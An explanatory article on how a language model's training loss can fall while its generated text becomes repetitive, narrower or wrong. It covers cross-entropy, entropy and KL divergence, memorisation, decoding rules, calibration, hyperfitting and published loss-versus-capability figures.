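# When Training Loss Falls but a Model's Outputs Get Worse

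## What does training loss measure, and how can it fall while outputs get worse?

Training loss is the number that a training program minimises as it adjusts a machine-learning model to its data. For a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers usually take a falling loss as a sign of progress. But the loss can keep falling while the model's outputs become repetitive, uniform or wrong, because it measures how well the model predicts existing text, usually written by people, rather than the quality of the text the model generates.

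### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

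Suppose the real text continues with "all". The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, −ln 0.44, or 0.82. For "that", it would have been 2.53. These values are in nats; base-2 logarithms would give bits. A token with probability 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The training loss, technically called cross-entropy loss, is the average over all the tokens of the training text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers this average. Held-out loss is the same average on text of the same kind that the developers kept out of training.

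Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens has a loss of ln 4 = 1.386 nats and a perplexity of 4. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens should start with a loss near ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. The machine-learning writer Raschka recommends checking this, since a much lower starting loss suggests a bug. Loss and perplexity both depend on how the vocabulary splits text into tokens, so they compare models fairly only when the models use the same vocabulary.

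### The floor under the loss

Entropy is the average surprise of outcomes drawn from a distribution, measured with that distribution's own probabilities. For the four probabilities above it is 0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53, or 1.21 nats. Four equally likely words have an entropy of 1.386 nats, the most that four words can have. If one word is certain, the entropy is zero. Human text has entropy too, because people continue the same opening in different ways.

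Suppose that in real texts the four words follow the opening equally often, while the model's probabilities stay unequal. Its expected loss is a quarter of (0.82 + 1.11 + 1.90 + 2.53), or 1.59 nats. Even a perfect model would have an expected loss of 1.386 nats. The difference, 0.20 nats, is the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is the extra expected loss from predicting with the model's distribution instead of the one that produced the data.

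The general case takes two lines. Write p for the probabilities in the data and q for those of the model, and sum over all possible next tokens:

expected loss = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

expected loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence from the data to the model

The first line only adds and subtracts the same quantity, Σ p ln p. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the data exactly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives this decomposition as an exact identity for any model and notes that the entropy term depends only on the task. Scaling therefore cannot bring the loss below the entropy. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) used the same decomposition to interpret its loss curves. For each kind of data, it fitted a constant as an estimate of the entropy and treated the part of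 the loss that shrinks with more computing power as an approximation to the KL divergence. In the theory of *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), successful training drives the KL term to zero and leaves the entropy of the data.

Nobody knows the exact floor for English, because a model's loss gives only an upper bound on it. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured surprise per character with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, surprise was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context. They also found significantly higher surprise per character on poems than on web text or Wikipedia. They leave open whether poetry is inherently harder to predict or the models had trained on less of it. Either way, a loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text it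 was measured on.

The identity means that the loss can fall in two ways. The KL divergence can shrink, which is what people mean by learning, or the entropy of the data can shrink, which only means that the data became easier to predict. With the four equally likely continuations, the best achievable loss was 1.386 nats. If the data changes so that only two of the four occur, equally often, the best achievable loss drops to ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A model that achieves the best loss on both datasets therefore halves its loss without learning anything more about the original data.

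A model whose training loss falls on narrowed data has probably become worse at predicting the original data. Suppose that after training on the narrowed data, the model gives each of the two surviving continuations a probability of 0.495 and each of the two missing ones 0.005. Its training loss is now 0.70 nats. On the original data, the loss is 0.70 nats for half of the tokens and 5.30 for the other half, for an average of 3.00. Perplexity on the original data has risen from 4 to 20 while training loss fell steadily.

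Held-out loss on the original data easily detects the problem in this example, but it is less reliable when what has vanished is rare. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, prove that no finite test sample can reliably rank models by KL divergence, because events too rare to appear in the sample can determine its value. For example, if a kind of document appears once in 10,000 and each one adds 100,000 nats to a model's loss, it raises the expected loss by 10 nats per document, yet a test set of 1,000 documents will contain none of them about nine times out of ten.

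### From probabilities to text

During training, the model predicts each token from the real text that precedes it. Giving the true token a low probability increases the loss, but the next prediction still uses the true token as context. This is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). When the model generates text, it adds each token it produces to the context for later predictions, so that context can contain the model's own mistakes, which training never included.

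In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and programs. They compared each model's loss on the human continuation with the entropy of its predictions as it wrote its own. The two would match in a well-calibrated model. As the text went on, the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy on the models' own text rose, a sign of growing incoherence. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found this rise in entropy in GPT-2 and an older type of network. In the 2025 study, larger models were better calibrated on code but only slightly better on prose. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at the typical rate of improvement for prose, cutting the calibration error tenfold would take ten billion times as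 much data.

A small KL divergence does not rule out the drift. In the worst case, a model with divergence ε can be off by ε + √(εt) nats at the t-th token. If ε = 0.01, the gap can reach about 3.2 nats by the thousandth token. The actual gap may be smaller, but a good average on real text only loosely constrains a long generation.

A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which cuts the entropy of the choice from 1.21 nats to about 0.2. Changing the decoding rule or the temperature can change the output, but it doesn't change the model or its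 loss.

Jurafsky and Martin describe greedily decoded text as generic and often repetitive, and purely randomly sampled text as prone to weird sentences, because the many improbable tokens together make up a sizeable share of those sampled. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, plot both failures in text generated from the prompt "The cat". The output becomes repetitive when the entropy falls below the range typical of a reference text, and turns into gibberish when it rises well above that range.

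### How far samples and likelihood can separate

Neither accumulated error nor a bad decoding rule is necessary for a gap between loss and quality. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, present a short proof, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model p and a terrible model q that emits only noise. Build a mixture that uses q for 99% of its samples and p for the remaining 1%. Almost everything it generates is noise. But the probability it gives to any real sample x is at least 0.01 p(x), since the noise component can only add to that. Taking logarithms,

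−ln[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≤ −ln p(x) + ln 100

The mixture's loss is therefore at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats per sample higher than the good model's, however large each sample is. For comparison, two models' losses on a 32-by-32-pixel image can differ by thousands of nats. For a document of 1,000 tokens, the mixture's extra loss is at most 0.0046 nats per token, which would be hard to see on a training chart.

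A model can also produce convincing images yet have a poor likelihood on new ones, as a lookup table does when it stores enough training images. Theis and colleagues conclude that the visual quality of samples and the likelihood are largely independent.

Their paper also argues that likelihood is still a useful measure, because the mixture works well in tasks that begin with real input, which quickly reveals which component fits. The same reasoning applies to text, where a mixture that usually generates noise without a prompt can still continue a real prompt well. Suppose the good component has a loss of 3 nats per real token and the noise component has a loss of 10.8. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of noise, and each real token multiplies the odds for the good component by e^7.8, or about 2,400. After one token of a prompt, the mixture puts 96% of its weight on the good component, and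 after two tokens more than 99.99%.

That seriously limits how well the argument applies to chatbots, which always start from a prompt. The mixture is also artificial, and an ordinary training run would be unlikely to reach it. The proof shows that a good loss does not guarantee good samples, but finding out how often the two diverge in practice requires experiments.

### Quality, variety and correctness

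"Worse" can mean at least three things. Quality is whether a single output reads as coherent, competent text. Variety is how much the outputs differ when the model answers the same prompt many times. Correctness is whether an output is true or solves the problem. A model that answers every request for a story idea with the same polished, suitable idea has lost only variety. A fluent but false biography fails only on correctness.

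Quality and diversity can move in opposite directions. The usual remedy for drifting text is to forbid improbable tokens at each step, which Cao and colleagues describe as trading diversity for quality. A single score hides such trades. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) made this case for image and text generators and proposed separate scores for precision (how much of the output resembles real data) and recall (how much of the real data the output covers). In its tests, one family of image generators made poorer pictures than another but was less prone to omitting whole kinds of picture.

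Of the three, correctness is the least closely tied to the loss. Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in next-token training enforces truth. The loss depends on both how often the model is right and how confident it is. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability. If 90% of its answers are right and its confidence is 0.6, its loss is 0.55 nats. If accuracy drops to 85% but confidence rises to 0.85, the loss falls to 0.42 nats even though more answers are wrong. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) use the same simplified set-up to work out when this happens.

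They also trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, saved it every 100 steps, and compared loss with accuracy across the saved versions. On strings of the lengths used in training, lower loss went closely with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst losses. Averaging loss over a long output can also obscure a serious error. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.001 at one position out of 1,000, that adds only 0.007 nats to the average, even if the token is a digit that the whole answer depends on.

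### Where the two curves part

Some cases are caused by programming errors, while others occur even when the code is correct. Raschka lists several such errors. For example, a missing mask can let the model see the tokens it is supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without making the model better at predicting them. Converting the output back into text with the wrong vocabulary produces nonsense even if the model is sound.

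One is memorisation. The identity above holds for any source of data, including the training sample itself, and a finite sample has very little entropy. Suppose the sample is 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each. A model that stores them all and reproduces each with equal probability has a loss of ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats per document, or 0.014 nats per token, far less than any model could achieve on fresh text. Its outputs may read very well, since they are copies, but measuring loss on held-out text reveals the memorisation.

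The data can also become easier to predict, as in the narrowing example. This happens when developers fine-tune a model on a small range of answers. It also happens when they train a new model on text that an earlier model generated, which can lead to model collapse. In the example, the outputs become less varied first, and the quality of each remaining output may not decline.

A decoder can seek out text that barely affects the training loss. The loss weights each text by how often it occurs, and even the most probable text may hardly ever occur. Ahmed and Singh give the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, yet it comes up in only 0.08% of trials, while sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads account for more than half. A model could be badly wrong about sequences like the all-heads one with almost no increase in loss, and a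 decoder that searches for maximum probability can fall into the likelihood trap by choosing them.

After the first stage of training, the loss often measures something other than average surprise. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and many of its losses fall when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Suppose the better answer's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while the worse one's falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 10, so the loss falls. But the model now produces the better answer half as often, and the probability that it produces an answer outside the pair has risen from 70% to 89%.

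In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the loss. The reward is a score from another model or from a program that checks the final answer, and either one is a proxy for what people want from the output. If the scoring model gives higher scores to long or confident answers, training will produce more of them whether or not they are better. Even a checker that makes no mistakes does not reward variety. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten correct solutions (an entropy of 2.30 nats) gets the same full score as a model that always writes the same one (an entropy of zero).

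## Does a lower loss usually mean a better model?

A lower loss usually means a better model if the models were trained on the same data and the loss is measured on text outside the training set. Researchers rely on this when they compare losses to choose between two designs. The rule is less reliable when the training data differ or when reinforcement learning follows, and in a few experiments output improved while held-out loss rose.

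### Equal loss, equal ability

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the rule that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. They credit the finding to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who saw it hold across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Lourie and colleagues rely on the correspondence when they rank designs by loss in models of 4 to 268 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and assume the ranking will carry over to useful tasks.

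*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Models with equal loss scored about the same on tests, whether a small model reached that loss after long training or a large one after short training.

Even when models with the same loss get the same score on a particular test, that score may not improve steadily as loss falls. It can stay flat and then jump, or fall before it rises. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. A lower loss is therefore good evidence of broader ability but much weaker evidence about any one task.

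Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, provide a more demanding check by varying how the models used their data. Some models were trained on a corpus once, others were trained on it repeatedly, and others were also trained on paraphrases of it. Lower held-out loss came with better benchmark scores across these settings.

A lower loss doesn't reliably indicate a better model when the models were trained on different corpora. A model trained mostly on code will probably have a lower loss on code than an equally able model trained mostly on novels. For this reason, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay that compares training methods and public corpora from 2019 to 2025, rules out ranking the resulting models by loss on a fixed dataset.

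### Loss in the strongest models

Leading AI companies rarely publish their losses, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large corpus. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress and gives OpenAI's figures.

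*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Each loss was measured on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase, after pretraining (the initial training on next-token prediction). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

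*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that OpenAI's chart shows the usual loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the true next tokens. On that reading, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it gave the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%. Raschka notes that the loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, and finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived performance.

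Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The table sets pretraining loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The numbers come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within a company.

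| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
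| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among Anthropic's 2026 models, a lower loss almost always goes with a higher score. The only exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. These results don't show how much of the gain came from the lower loss, because Anthropic may also have improved the later stages of training over the same months.

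The three OpenAI models at the top of the table show how much later training can raise a model's score. o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, which didn't have that training, has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. It still scores 10 points more than GPT-4o, which didn't have that training either, so a lower loss does go with a higher score when the later training is similar. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

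Outsiders can estimate the size of the two effects using open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear formula using only that loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in index scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace was possible with no improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to leading companies' closed models.

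In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also questions OpenAI's curve, since OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o and the held-out set is small. Other critics have suggested that newer models predict code better simply because developers train them on more of it. Ivanov's results partly ease this concern, because the estimates changed little whether loss was measured on code, web text or miscellaneous writing. Still, 机器之心 reports that in METR's analysis, the acceleration in OpenAI's loss did not produce an equal acceleration in the capabilities index, so the same drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability.

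### Confidence and accuracy

A lower loss can also come from greater confidence. Suppose two models answer the same two yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 both times, so it gets both right. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on the first question and 0.45 on the second, so it gets only the first right. Model B still has the lower average cross-entropy loss, about 0.40 compared with 0.60 for Model A.

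Loss of A = (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60 nats, a perplexity of 1.82

Loss of B = (0.01 + 0.80)/2 = 0.40 nats, a perplexity of 1.50

Model B has a lower loss than Model A but half the accuracy. Its loss is low because it assigns nearly all the probability to the correct answer on the first question and only narrowly favors a wrong answer on the second. If it had assigned as much probability to that wrong answer as it did to the correct one on the first question, its loss would have been 2.31 nats, far higher than A's.

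A little calculus shows when such trades pay off. Take the simplified model that Veličković, Barbero and colleagues studied, which is right on a share a of the questions and always gives its chosen answer the probability c:

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time but gives its answers a probability of only 0.6. Raising its accuracy to 91% would lower the loss by about 0.004 nats, while raising the probability to 0.61 would lower it by about 0.0125 nats, about three times as much.

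That advantage disappears when confidence matches accuracy (c = a). At that point, a small change in confidence has almost no effect on the loss, and any further increase makes it worse. Among models that are calibrated in this sense and right more than half the time, a lower loss always means higher accuracy. In this simple setting, ranking by loss can therefore go wrong only if at least one of the models is miscalibrated.

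With more than two possible answers, loss can fall for a long time without changing any of the model's choices. For example, a model might give the right option on a four-option question a probability of 0.10 and one wrong option 0.60. After more training, the right option has 0.25 and the wrong one 0.65, because probability has shifted to both from the other two options. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.39 nats, but the model still picks the wrong option.

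Accuracy on knowledge questions can lag behind improvements in loss. In experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and only then rose. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the comparison between the right answer and the wrong options. The score depends on how much probability the model gives to a few specific wrong options, and the loss on the right answer doesn't measure how much each of them gets.

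### Gains that cancel out

The average loss can fall slowly while the losses on individual texts change a lot, because a training step that lowers the average can still raise the loss on some texts.

Average training loss can fall even when the loss on some examples rises. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the slope of the loss is 3 on one example and −2 on another, so the average slope is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the parameter by −0.05. The loss on the first example falls by about 0.15 and the loss on the second rises by about 0.10. The average falls by about 0.025, so a chart of training loss would show a small improvement.

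Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that early in training, a language model's loss abruptly begins to improve much more slowly. They attribute this slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which the gradients for different examples become systematically opposed, so that progress on some examples undoes progress on others. Larger models reached a lower loss before the slowdown and improved faster after it.

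Zero-sum learning mainly explains why progress slows, and it does not imply that a model gets worse overall. But someone who uses the model only for a kind of text on which its loss rose will see it get worse. A single average held-out loss does not reveal this decline, but separate losses for each language, subject or type of document would reveal it.

### Memorisation and overfitting

A training sample contains only some of the ways people might continue a text. Suppose four continuations of a phrase are equally common in general, but the phrase occurs only once in the sample, followed by one of them. At first, the model learns general patterns that help it predict both the sample and new text. Once it has mostly learned those, the easiest way to reduce the training loss further is to store details of the sample, such as which continuation followed that phrase.

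If the model comes to assign a probability of 0.97 to the continuation it has memorized and 0.01 to each of the other three, its training loss on that token is 0.03 nats. On new text, where all four occur equally often, its average loss is 3.46 nats. A model that had kept the probabilities equal would have a loss of 1.39 nats. When this happens on enough tokens, the held-out loss starts rising while the training loss keeps falling. This is overfitting, and the model's output increasingly reproduces the training sample.

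A model has too little capacity to memorise a large corpus wholesale. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could therefore store only about 0.18 bits per token, whereas a loss of 2 nats is about 2.9 bits per token. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised particular texts less as they began to generalise.

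A model can store some passages word for word while its average held-out loss looks good. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of passages from their training data and checked whether the models reproduced the rest exactly. By this test, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Copying increased with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage occurred in the data.

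Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) that larger models memorised a larger share of their data before any overfitting appeared. Held-out loss therefore starts to rise only after a model has begun copying, and sometimes it never rises. Comparing generated text with the training data is a more direct check. Image models can also come to memorise their training data when they train on images that earlier models generated.

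### What repeated data are worth

Developers repeat data when they have more computing power than fresh text. Qin and colleagues measured the value of repetition by training models of 14 to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion fresh tokens, plus up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. They fitted the held-out loss with this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

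N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of extra ones. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The important quantity is η, the value of an extra token relative to a fresh one. If r is the number of extra passes through the data, then

η = (R/r)(1 − e^(−r/R))

In this formula, R is a ceiling on what extra passes can be worth, measured in fresh copies of the corpus. With the constants that Qin and colleagues fitted for repetition, a model of 600 million parameters trained on 20 fresh tokens per parameter has a ceiling of about 4. Three extra passes are worth about 2.1 fresh copies, and ten are worth 3.7. For a model of 14 million parameters, the ceiling is about 19. The ceiling is lower for larger models and for models that already have plenty of fresh data for their size.

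A common rule of thumb recommends about four passes over the data. When Qin and colleagues extrapolated their formula, the rule held only for models of around 3 billion parameters with a standard amount of data, and larger models did best with fewer passes. Paraphrasing helped small models most, and the extrapolation predicted little benefit from it at 7 billion parameters or more.

In Qin and colleagues' formula, the loss can level off but never rise, so the formula cannot describe outright overfitting. They also tuned weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation, to get the lowest held-out loss. A developer who repeats data without such tuning may do worse. Qin and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lovelace and colleagues (2026), whose formula adds a penalty that depends on the model's size and covers cases where further passes over the data raise the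 loss.

Repeating even a small part of the training data many times can do serious damage to a model. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training tokens, and left the other 90% unique. A model with 800 million parameters trained this way performed like one with 400 million. They suggest that memorising the repeated text uses up a large part of the model's capacity and weakens mechanisms that help it generalise.

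### When held-out loss rises and outputs improve

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* that overfitting could improve a model's writing, even though it should make the model worse at everything except recalling its training sample. They took pretrained language models and trained them further on 2,000 passages of 256 tokens each. After 20 passes through this set, the training loss was close to zero and the held-out loss was much higher than before.

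The models' greedily decoded text, which is usually repetitive, became more varied. Human judges preferred it, even to text that the original models produced by randomly sampling from the likelier tokens. The effect appeared in models of several sizes and in a model that generates images piece by piece. Copying does not seem to explain the effect, because the models rarely repeated passages from the small training set, and their text remained good when the researchers blocked copying.

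The hyperfitted models put nearly all of their probability on one token at each step, even on new text, which is why their held-out loss is poor. Suppose a model gives its top-ranked word a probability of 0.98, but people would write that word only 40% of the time, and the model gives whichever other word they choose only 0.001. Its expected loss at that point is 4.15 nats. Greedy decoding always picks the top token, so the poor probabilities below it don't affect the generated text. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that hyperfitting moves desirable tokens to the top of the ranking. It remains unclear why training on such a small sample should improve the ranking for unrelated prompts.

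When models are pretrained on repeated data, benchmark scores can also keep improving after held-out loss starts to rise. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report this in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing tokens in any order, for many passes over limited data. One diffusion model with a billion parameters, trained on only a billion unique tokens, scored over 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday scenes, and over 33% on MMLU. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

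Their explanation is that a multiple-choice score depends on the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. That gap kept widening after the held-out loss began to rise. For example, the right option might have a loss of 2.0 nats and the best wrong one 1.9. If overfitting raises these to 2.5 and 2.8, the model predicts the right answer's text less well but now chooses that answer.

Image classifiers had shown the same split years before. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures into 100 categories (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its error rate dropped from 29% to 27%. The network was becoming more accurate but also overconfident. Raising the temperature corrected most of the overconfidence without changing the network's top-ranked category.

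A rising held-out loss means that the model has become worse at assigning probabilities to new text, which matters for random sampling and for any use of the probabilities themselves. Greedy text and multiple-choice answers depend on how the model ranks the options. Those rankings can improve while the loss rises, so a higher loss doesn't prove that these outputs are worse. However, the evidence for hyperfitting comes from open-ended writing, which is judged mostly on how it sounds, and gives no reason to expect more accurate facts or better reasoning.

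### Which loss to trust

Training loss on repeated data is the least reliable measure, because memorisation alone can bring it close to zero. Held-out loss is much more informative, but only if the text is absent from the training data. Ivanov used text from after every model's training cutoff, which rules out most memorisation. A private codebase such as OpenAI's can serve the same purpose, although chance and changes in the training mix affect the loss more when the test set is small or specialised.

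Held-out loss is a good way to choose between two models pretrained on the same corpus, especially when the gap is large and appears across several kinds of text. If the models use different tokenizers, their losses must be compared in a common unit, such as loss per character. If held-out loss rises during repeated training on the same data, it is worth checking benchmarks before discarding the later versions, since the rise may reflect overconfidence more than lost ability.

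Loss becomes less reliable once developers have a reason to aim for a particular value. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. 机器之心 describes Kaplan's more realistic concern that a company facing a limit on loss could change the end of pretraining to make its loss look worse, with little effect on the finished product. The base model's loss also doesn't reflect anything that later training changed, so developers also need to test the finished model's outputs directly.

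## Why is the most probable text often poor?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and one way to generate text is to search for the most probable one. For stories, articles and other open-ended writing, this search usually produces something dull, repetitive or even empty, and a random sample from the same model often reads better. Lowering the training loss doesn't reliably solve this problem.

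### How a decoder chooses

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but that doesn't always produce the most probable text. For example, a model might give "A" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "B" 0.4. If the most probable continuation of "A" has a probability of 0.3 and that of "B" has 0.9, greedy decoding produces a text with a probability of 0.18 and misses one with 0.36.

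Beam search would find the second text, because it keeps several partial texts at once. With a beam width of 5, it extends each of five partial texts by every token in the vocabulary and keeps the five results with the highest total log-probability. It can still miss the most probable text if that text begins with unlikely tokens. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a width of 2 to 5 is usually enough, and sampling is now more common for open-ended text because it gives more varied results.

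Sampling usually begins by adjusting the probabilities. A temperature of T replaces each token's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

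The four words in the textbook example have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three and rescales their probabilities to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling because no fixed k suits every context. Hundreds of words may fit at one point in a story and only one or two at the next. A small k would exclude good words in the first case, and a large k would admit bad ones in the second.

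### The most probable sequence is untypical

In the earlier coin example, the most probable sequence hardly ever came up. Counting the surprise in each throw shows why. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use a similar coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. Each head carries 0.737 bits of surprise and each tail 1.322 bits. Over 100 throws:

all heads: 100 × 0.737 = 73.7 bits

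60 heads and 40 tails: 60 × 0.737 + 40 × 1.322 = 97.1 bits

If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are about 1.4 × 10^28 of those sequences and only one that is all heads. Greedy decoding would produce only heads even with a perfect model of this coin.

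Information theorists call a sequence typical if its average surprise per symbol is close to the entropy of the process, which is 0.971 bits per throw for this coin. As sequences get longer, the typical ones together have nearly all the probability. This theorem does not strictly apply to language models that can end a text, as Meister and colleagues point out, but the coin is still a useful analogy.

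The most probable sequence is closer to a typical one when each step is less uncertain. If the coin landed heads 99.9% of the time, 90% of runs would be all heads, so the most probable sequence would also be the usual one. Maximising probability should therefore do less harm when the prompt almost determines the answer, as in a short factual question.

### Where quality starts to fall

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) measured how the quality of text varies with its probability. GPT-2 with 774 million parameters was given the first 20 words of existing texts and continued each for exactly 30 tokens. A pool of 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

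On average, the ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern the likelihood trap. Over 30 tokens, a log-probability of −58 averages −1.9 nats per token, which is a geometric mean probability of about 14%.
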